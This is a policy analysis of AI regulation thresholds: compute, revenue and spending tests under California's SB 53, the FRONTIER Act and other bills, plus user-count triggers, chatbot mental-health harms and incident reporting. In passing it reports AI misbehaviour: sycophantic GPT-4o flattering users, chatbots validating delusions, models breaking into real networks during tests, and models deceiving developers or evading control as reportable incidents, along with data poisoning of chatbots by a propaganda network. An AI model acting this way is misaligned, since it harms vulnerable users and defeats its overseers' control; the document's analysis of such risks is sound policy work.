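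Under the definitions that the California Department of Technology must review each year, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it halfway therefore still qualifies. Nothing in the definition ends that status if the company's later models are smaller.

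The company must also have used that much computing power itself. Suppose a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The result is a frontier model, because the definition counts later training along with the original run, but the startup is not a frontier developer. This protects thousands of small companies that adapt other people's models, but a startup could also fine-tune away a model's safeguards without any duties under SB 53.

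The revenue test includes affiliates, so a research lab with no sales counts as large if it belongs to a big internet company, while an independent lab with the same model and staff does not.

The number of companies that can meet the compute test depends mostly on money. Suppose a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are developing frontier systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have far more than $500 million in revenue, and each has probably trained at least one model above the threshold, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to confirm this.

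Some well-known developers are probably exempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

### The original case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the best-known argument for this kind of test in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely, because it correlated with capabilities and therefore with risk. Companies could also express it as a single number and estimate it before training, and outsiders could verify it. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, before testing the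 model itself.

Training compute and capability were strongly correlated at the time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. GPT-4 was far more capable, and most developers expected larger training runs to keep improving their models.

The specific figure of 10^26 had less support. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that level to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the next generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

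OpenAI released o1, part of that generation, in September 2024. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, rather than building a much larger version of GPT-4, and it performed much better than other models in mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Coding skill matters for cyberattacks, so the threshold would not have covered a model with at least one of the capabilities that worried legislators.

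Training compute has also become harder to define. In 2024 developers typically spent about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share for later stages such as reinforcement learning at 10% to 20%. SB 53 counts those later stages but leaves open some questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it's unclear whether the repeated work counts. It's also unclear whether a developer must count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another.

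A company's choices about which operations to count can decide whether the law applies. For example, training a model might take 8.5 × 10^25 operations without restarts. Restarts might add 10^25, and generating the training data another 10^25. The total is then 8.5 × 10^25, 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, depending on what the company includes, and only the last figure exceeds the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would choose one of the first two, and a regulator would need detailed records of the training run to challenge that total.

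### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published direct evidence of how far capability had diverged from training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing a clarification by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It therefore covers roughly the same stages of training as SB 53's definition.

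McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments. A regulator with the right to inspect data centers and records could probably still verify a training run, but researchers and journalists working from public information misjudged the compute. California's annual review must consider whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers, and on this evidence they can't do so reliably.

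Anthropic can still fall under SB 53 despite the disclosure. A single model above 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceed that threshold. Anthropic's revenue then makes it a large frontier developer. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the models above the threshold include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, though the company hasn't said so.

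The effect on individual models is greater, because many of the law's duties apply only to frontier models. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then finds better methods that let it train a more capable successor with only 8 × 10^25. The company must publish a risk assessment summary when it releases the older model, but not when it releases the newer and more dangerous one. It may still publish one voluntarily, as large developers often do. If the company had never trained the older model, it would have no duties under the law.

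McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, outside the scope of regulation.

One company's figures can't show how many of the industry's models fall below the threshold. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a larger share of their models may exceed 10^26. But methods spread between companies, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. The threshold would then miss more models every year.

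Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned in July 2025 that better algorithms could make compute a worse proxy, and that some capable models were probably already below the proposed thresholds. They took some reassurance from a forecast that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any threshold drawn at the time, although the law would then also cover many ordinary models. Anthropic's disclosure supports their warning and makes the forecast less reassuring, because some models that advanced the frontier stayed below 10^26.

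### A lower threshold or a different measurement

The simplest fix is to lower the training compute threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 operations, which it called a starting point, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish acknowledged that this could bring more Claude models under regulation and might affect Anthropic more than most other companies. The EU already presumes that models above 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

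At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many startups could afford. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that used this threshold and that he attributed to Anthropic, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is strong against a law with only a compute test, since computing power keeps getting cheaper, but much weaker if the law also has a revenue or spending test. Combined with California's revenue test, a threshold of 10^25 would add many models from companies that already have the heavier duties, but hardly any from startups.

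A lower threshold would still become outdated as training methods improved. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which reflects better methods as well as more computing power. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and researchers often express it as perplexity. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

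In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so it would have missed much of what made o1 better than its predecessors.

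This proposal was for voluntary limits, and using loss as a legal test would raise further problems. A model's loss depends on which text it has to predict, so a regulator would need a standard sample and would have to keep it secret, or companies could train on it. A developer can forecast the final loss but can't measure it until pretraining ends. Compute still has a clear advantage for duties that must begin before training.

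### Regulating the company by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide whom to regulate based on a property of the company, such as its total annual spending on AI research and development or on computing power, rather than a property of its models. US law often takes this approach in banking and insurance, where companies constantly change their products and a rule tied to a particular product quickly becomes outdated.

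Spending has several advantages over training compute as a test. It includes failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. A company that develops a more efficient algorithm remains covered as long as it keeps investing. Accountants already record most of the necessary figures, and hiding $1 billion of spending is harder than moving a model from just above a compute threshold to just below it.

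The approach also suits dangers that don't come from one finished model. Someone might steal a company's unpublished algorithms, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor its AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should address the developer's activities as a whole, including risks like these. They would fit rules about particular models into this broader system.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that a cheap model can be dangerous. A small team that copied a leading model's abilities by training on its answers might spend $10 million, far below any threshold meant for the largest companies. A compute threshold would probably miss the team too, so the law needs other protections whichever measure it uses. A test based only on spending would also cover a carmaker that invests $2 billion a year in self-driving software, so legislators would have to limit it to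 developers of general-purpose models. Regulators would then have to decide whether a model is general-purpose, though that is easier than determining how many operations its training took.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes close to this approach. It has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. At the chip prices used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the bill could cover a wealthy developer even if all its models were well below California's threshold. The foundation objects that companies will struggle to comply if every state adopts its own definition.

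### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines spending with compute. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026. That text uses the same compute test as California, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the money that the company and its affiliates took in and spent over the previous 36 months:

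- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have done so. Very large developers also need an assessment by an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

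Since the figures are three-year totals, $50 million in revenue is only about $17 million a year. For most AI companies, the spending figure will therefore determine whether they are regulated. The table applies the July text and California's law to five invented companies, assuming each earns its revenue evenly over the three years.

| Company | Largest model (operations) | Revenue over 3 years | AI development spending over 3 years | California | FRONTIER Act |
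|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |
| Well-funded startup | 2 × 10^26 | $90 million | $1.2 billion | Frontier developer only | Large |
| Business software company | 1.5 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $900 million | Large | Frontier developer only |
| Research lab with no products | 2 × 10^26 | None | $4 billion | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only |
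| Efficient AI company | 8 × 10^25 | $40 billion | $30 billion | Exempt | Exempt |

The spending test adds companies like the startup, which has few customers but enough money to build a dangerous model, and which isn't subject to California's heavier duties. Leaving the research lab out of the higher tiers is harder to justify, since it spends more than three times as much as the startup and is left out only because it sells nothing. Requiring revenue as well as spending makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford to comply, but a lab that can spend $4 billion on development can afford an audit.

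The last row shows the most serious problem. Both higher tiers apply only to frontier developers, so a company that stays below 10^26 operations is exempt from them however much it spends. The bill adopts part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal but keeps the compute test they wanted to replace. If the rest of the industry becomes as efficient as Anthropic, that test could exempt some of the richest and most capable developers.

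The bill's revenue and spending tests are stricter than California's in some details. The bill applies them on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can enter a higher tier within weeks, whereas California looks at the previous calendar year. Development spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, so a company can't reduce its total by relabeling research as safety work. The spending also counts whether or not the company treats it as an investment for tax purposes. But the bill defines affiliates as entities linked "through an intermediary", and read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could matter for a lab that relies on its parent's money.

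#### Weighing benefits against risk

For the largest companies, the bill sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which the state laws don't do. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of both. The verification organizations apply this standard in their assessments.

An example with invented numbers shows how it might work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

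0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million = $1 billion a year

If the model's expected benefits are worth $5 billion a year, it passes with no further safeguards. It would pass even if a $20 million filter could halve the risk, because the definition requires only that the benefits be greater than the risk. The definition also allows more risk for a more useful model, so one with expected benefits of $50 billion a year could pass with an almost 50% annual chance of catastrophe.

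Few people would accept that result, and an assessor could avoid it by giving extra weight to very large losses. The bill allows this but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify how to value benefits, or whether to count benefits already available from a safer model. A fixed limit on risk, of the kind Koessler and colleagues favor, would at least not become looser as models became more profitable. Even so, the bill's standard is more demanding than anything in the state laws.

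The bill gives assessing organizations a reason to be careful. The Commerce Department must revoke an organization's license if models that the organization verified fail to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The official would review them at least every two years, decide whether to raise them and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

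Letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it is reasonable when the threshold is in dollars. Inflation gradually brings smaller companies above a fixed dollar figure, and raising the figure keeps the law aimed at the same kind of company. There is also a democratic argument for letting an agency relieve companies of duties on its own while allowing only Congress to extend those duties to more companies.

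The same rule could prevent the most important correction to a compute threshold, which is lowering it. The U.S. House of Representatives text directs the official to choose thresholds that include the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in algorithms. Those improvements usually justify a lower threshold. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. The official could conclude that the threshold was nine times too high but could not lower it without a new act of Congress. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold in either direction, and California's Department of Technology can at least recommend a lower figure.

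### The proposals of November 2026

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version in November that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops a more powerful successor, which then does the same.

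Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stricter rules. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but gives no threshold for compute, revenue or spending. The sponsors were still asking experts to advise on the text, so they could still take Anthropic's disclosure into account.

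California may widen its own law first. A state report that Governor Newsom announced on 18 November recommends baseline safety standards "that all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, those standards would cover a two-person startup, so legislators would still need a test of size or danger for the more expensive requirements, such as independent testing throughout a model's development.

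The report also recommends that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. This would regulate companies for what they do, regardless of their size or computing power, so it could reach an efficient developer that a compute test misses. But most AI companies already use AI to write code, so legislators would have to decide how much of the work a model must do before it counts as developing its own successor. The governor's announcement describes a model that designs its successor "without human input", and a company could avoid that definition by having an engineer approve each design.

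## Which harms does each trigger miss?

User thresholds suit harms that build up through everyday use, while catastrophe definitions suit single terrible events. Two simple models with invented rates illustrate why, but neither applies to dangers that arise before a product has outside users.

### How harm grows with the number of users

Harm from ordinary use adds up:

harm per week = weekly users × rate of harm × size of each harm

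Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in every million people who use it in a given week. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count. A service of that size would cause 1,200 cases a week, or about 62,000 a year. None would meet the threshold of more than 50 victims in a "single incident" in California's definition of catastrophic risk, because each case involves one person.

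Doctors might not notice the pattern either. About 15% of the world's population would use this service, so a city of 3 million people would have about 450,000 users and roughly one case every two weeks. Only someone with data from many cities, most likely the company, could see that the cases had something in common.

Reach is a good guide to this kind of harm only if the rate is similar across services, and often it won't be. A companion app with a million users that harms one in 1,000 of them each week would cause 1,000 cases a week, nearly as many as the service with 1.2 billion users. This is an argument for thresholds like China's for emotional companions, which are much lower than the EU's for search engines.

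Deliberate misuse needs a different model, because one success can be a disaster. If each of *N* users has a chance *p* of causing a disaster over some period, and they act independently, then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table uses a *p* of one in a billion and, for comparison, the same rate of ordinary harm as before.

| Users | Cases of ordinary harm per week | Chance of at least one disaster |
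|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1% |
| 45 million | 45 | 4.4% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 70% |

The chance of a disaster at first rises almost in proportion to the number of users, then levels off because it can't exceed 100%. A threshold applied to each service separately can miss much of this risk. Twenty services with 44 million users each would all fall below the Digital Services Act's threshold, but the chance that at least one of their 880 million users causes a disaster would be about 59%.

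The model's weakest assumption is that all users are equally dangerous. Almost nobody could make a nerve agent, whichever chatbot they used. Suppose instead that only 100 people in the world have the will and most of the skills, and that a chatbot would give each of them a 1% chance of success. If all 100 use it, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, which is again 63%, even if a billion harmless people use it too.

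In this version, the risk depends on whether those 100 people can get the model and how much it helps them. A determined person can open an account or download weights in minutes, so growth from 1 million to 45 million users may add few attackers. An obscure model with no safeguards might attract more attackers than a popular one that refuses dangerous requests. Reach is therefore only a partial guide to misuse. This fits the Joint Research Centre study's contrast between biases that spread through ordinary use and catastrophic risks that depend on capability.

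Both formulas give a risk of zero when a model has no users, which is wrong for some of the worst cases because they don't depend on the number of customers. Thieves could steal a model's weights before its release. A model could evade its developer's control during internal work, or reach outside systems while being tested, as several companies' models did in 2026 when they broke into real networks during cybersecurity tests. A company's own researchers could also use a model to discover something dangerous.

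### Signs of distress and harm from a chatbot

Mental health is the best-documented candidate for harm that adds up across many users, but the rate of that harm is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one group.

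ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to over a million people a week (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025) and the second to about 560,000.

These are estimates of how many people showed signs of distress. They would not be zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone, because any service with 800 million people on it has many users who are unwell. US government surveys typically find that about 5% of adults have seriously thought about suicide in the past year. That yearly figure isn't directly comparable with a weekly one, but it makes 0.15% unsurprising.

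The estimates also contain errors that are hard to avoid when events are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag about 1,090 people per million, only 90 of whom are ill. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer people at risk, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

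To estimate harm from the number of people in distress, a researcher would need to know how many of them received a bad reply and how many of those became worse than they would otherwise have been. The researcher would also have to account for people the chatbot helped, for instance by persuading them to call a crisis line.

In an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that the rate of replies that didn't fully comply with its standards fell by 65% in real conversations, but it didn't publish the rate itself. If 10% of the 1.2 million people in the suicide category had been getting such replies, about 42,000 a week would still get them after the improvement; if 1% had, about 4,200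 would. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, and a reply can break the company's standards without hurting anyone.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of reported harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Many accounts described isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four described a death by suicide.

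The accounts show that some people and families link severe harm to chatbots, but they can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. The reports were voluntary and unverified, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues present the results as an early signal and reject any conclusion about prevalence or causation. *AI psychosis* is a popular label, not a recognized diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether it should become one, calls the potential scale of the problem unclear.

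A user threshold is useful here because a regulator can apply it before anyone has settled causation. Even a very low rate of harm would add up to a great deal of harm across a billion users, which is reason enough to require the company to measure the rate. Under a trigger that required proof of harm, the company would measure it only if it chose to.

### Deaths that happen one at a time

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their allegations, reported by Fortune (2025), Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his mental health. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. In these conversations, they allege, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

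OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Both accounts could be largely accurate. A person can already be at serious risk and still come to harm because a chatbot handled the conversation badly. The chat logs can't show whether Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. The flagged messages do suggest that OpenAI's systems could recognize the danger.

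Other families have brought similar claims. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) described 12 cases before one San Francisco court. The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them, and five of those concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Not all of them involve a death, but even if they did and the families won every case, 33 deaths would be too few to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

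More deaths would not meet SB 53's catastrophic-outcome trigger, because each death is a separate event and the law has no rule for adding events together. The broader wording of the July 2025 draft might have allowed a lawyer to argue that hundreds of similar conversations should be counted together.

SB 53's list of conduct would exclude these deaths even if the law had a rule for adding up cases. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager isn't helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading anyone's control. The closest entry is conduct that would be murder if a person did it, but California generally treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime, which the list omits. The list would also exclude psychiatric harm short of death, even if it counts as a "serious injury". It might count, because in the copy of the law on AGORA that phrase lacks the word "physical",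 which appears in the rule on 24-hour reports.

#### Adding incidents together

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reporting system can combine incidents. They designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied them by hand to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that accumulated.

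In one difficult case, thousands of people, acting without coordination, used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Another difficult case was psychological harm from chatbots. The criteria escalated both cases only because one criterion let the assessors group incidents with the same root cause. Even then, the scale fitted both cases poorly. Neither reached level 4 in any one category of harm, and the scale had no good way to measure distress, dependence or loss of dignity, or to combine moderate scores from several categories.

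The grouping rule has a precedent in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at banks and other financial companies, requires them to combine incidents that share a root cause. If a faulty update blocks payments at 40 branches, the bank has to treat the failures as one incident.

An AI model can have a faulty update too. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a change to its GPT-4o model had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. Most of the harms with a known date in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied began between April and September 2025. If further evidence linked those cases to the update, a regulator could reasonably treat them as one incident with many victims. The timing alone is weak evidence, since chatbot use was also growing and the survey opened in August 2025, when people still remembered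 events from that spring and summer clearly.

Many harms have no clear starting point. If a chatbot is always slightly too agreeable, some people may come to harm every week for as long as the product exists. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. An event trigger that counts this steady harm as an incident applies permanently and no longer distinguishes an emergency from an ordinary week, while one that doesn't count it leaves the regulator unaware of the harm.

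They propose borrowing another idea from finance, where banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator might take OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users showing signs of psychosis or mania as a baseline, and require a report if it reached 0.09%. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that increase would mean 240,000 more people.

A trigger based on departures from a service's baseline would catch a bad update quickly but miss a constant harm, because a service that injured 1,200 people every week would never depart from its baseline. It also depends on companies using the same definitions and measuring continuously, which they don't yet do. Gomez and colleagues warn that until they do, developers will in effect set their own baselines.

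### High stakes before release

Cryptography provides a recent example of high stakes without wide use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in a useful time. These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they could affect every product that uses the same method, whereas a bug in one program affects only that program. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

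The public can't yet judge how large the danger is, because the companies have withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a notice from the US National Security Agency on 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement by three federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements could be consistent if the flaws endanger valuable secrets but are difficult to exploit. No catastrophe has happened, but the example shows that a model available only to a company's own staff can produce knowledge with very high stakes.

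A user threshold would have missed this because a model in a laboratory has no users. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess new features before launch wouldn't have helped either, because the discovery came during testing, not from a feature OpenAI was about to release.

SB 53 fits better because it covers the development, storage and internal use of frontier models. A company would have to consider the risk that thieves could steal the weights and have the model empty bank accounts without supervision. But the more obvious danger is that criminals could learn of a flaw that a model had discovered and use it to steal $2 billion in one night. The law's definition probably excludes that theft, however large, because people would have carried it out.

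The discovery also doesn't appear to be a critical safety incident, since it injured nobody and the models didn't deceive their developers or escape their control, as far as the companies have disclosed. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, but their joint statement doesn't mention a legal duty to do so. It also doesn't give the models' training compute. If training them took fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's duties for frontier models might not apply to them. That is possible, since Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 were below that level.

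The EU's capability route comes closest to covering a discovery like this, because the Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess and doesn't require the model to act alone. To cover such a discovery, a law needs a trigger based on what the model can do and a list of harms that includes those people cause with the model's help.

### Slow harms, and the case for leaving them out

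Political bias is even harder for a catastrophe definition to cover. Suppose 100 million voters use a chatbot whose answers slightly favor one party, and one in 1,000 changes their vote as a result. That is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. SB 53 excludes this harm on several grounds, because nobody has died, no property is damaged and no one can say on which day it happened.

A user threshold doesn't guarantee coverage either. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* notes that the strict duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not when the person discusses whom to vote for. The second conversation is more likely to influence a vote. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, has asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules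 cover emotional dependence and manipulative design in ChatGPT.

Evidence about slow political harm is thin. Gomez and colleagues' most concrete example is the Pravda network, more than 280 websites that spread Russian government propaganda and, by their account, deliberately placed it where AI companies would collect it as training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. That rate is worrying for the questions the auditors chose, but it doesn't show how often ordinary people ask such questions or whether the answers change their beliefs.

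There is a good case for leaving gradual harms like this out of a catastrophe law. They leave time to collect evidence, publish it and change the product, whereas a government can't respond in time to a sudden disaster, so the law has to require precautions in advance. This is a reason to treat the two differently even if the gradual harm turns out to be larger in total.

A narrow definition also makes the duties clearer. A company can ask biologists whether its model helps people make a virus, and experts will broadly agree on what a bad result looks like. Experts are much less likely to agree on what counts as a politically neutral answer about immigration. If the law required neutral answers, officials would have to decide which opinions count as bias, and a government could use that power against chatbots that criticize it. In the United States, such a rule would probably also face a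 First Amendment challenge.

California's legislature also had reason to start small. Its findings describe a law that covers "the very most advanced" systems and avoids burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for future regulation. A bill that also covered bias, loneliness and addictive design would have needed more kinds of expertise, drawn more opposition and perhaps failed, as SB 1047 did even with a narrower aim.

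These arguments justify excluding political bias from SB 53 only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. SB 53 doesn't require companies to measure slow harms, so the evidence for future regulation will mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A duty to give researchers data, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would provide some of the missing evidence without requiring officials to decide what counts as neutral.

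The case for leaving suicides out of a catastrophe law is weaker. Deaths can't be reversed, and a coroner can date and count them even when the cause is in dispute. People can also agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager to die without agreeing on a theory of political neutrality. The better argument for leaving suicides out is that other laws can cover them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026 accusing OpenAI of a variety of illegal activities. Many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. None of those suits depends on a minimum number of victims in a single incident.

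## What should happen once harm has occurred? Severity thresholds in incident reporting and liability

Once an AI system has hurt someone, or nearly has, a law can require the company to report the event or to pay for the damage. Reporting takes some staff time and may embarrass the company, while liability for a disaster can cost billions. A severity threshold that suits one may therefore be wrong for the other.

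### What companies must report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. In the text on AGORA, the theft or alteration of model weights and the loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, counts without any injury if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

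Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them in September for an attack that injures a hospital patient. California's 15-day reporting period doesn't begin until the developer learns of the injury and connects it to the theft, so it can't begin before September. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft during the six months before the attack, when the state could have warned likely targets.

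New York's RAISE Act will use the same four kinds of incident from January, with a shorter reporting deadline. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition keeps a company from postponing its report by prolonging its investigation. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent risks matches California's.

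The bill that New York's legislature first passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much broader. It covered near misses, including the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this list with California's.

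The FRONTIER Act would restore some of what New York removed. The July text from the U.S. House counts unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control as critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of when it could reasonably believe that one had occurred.

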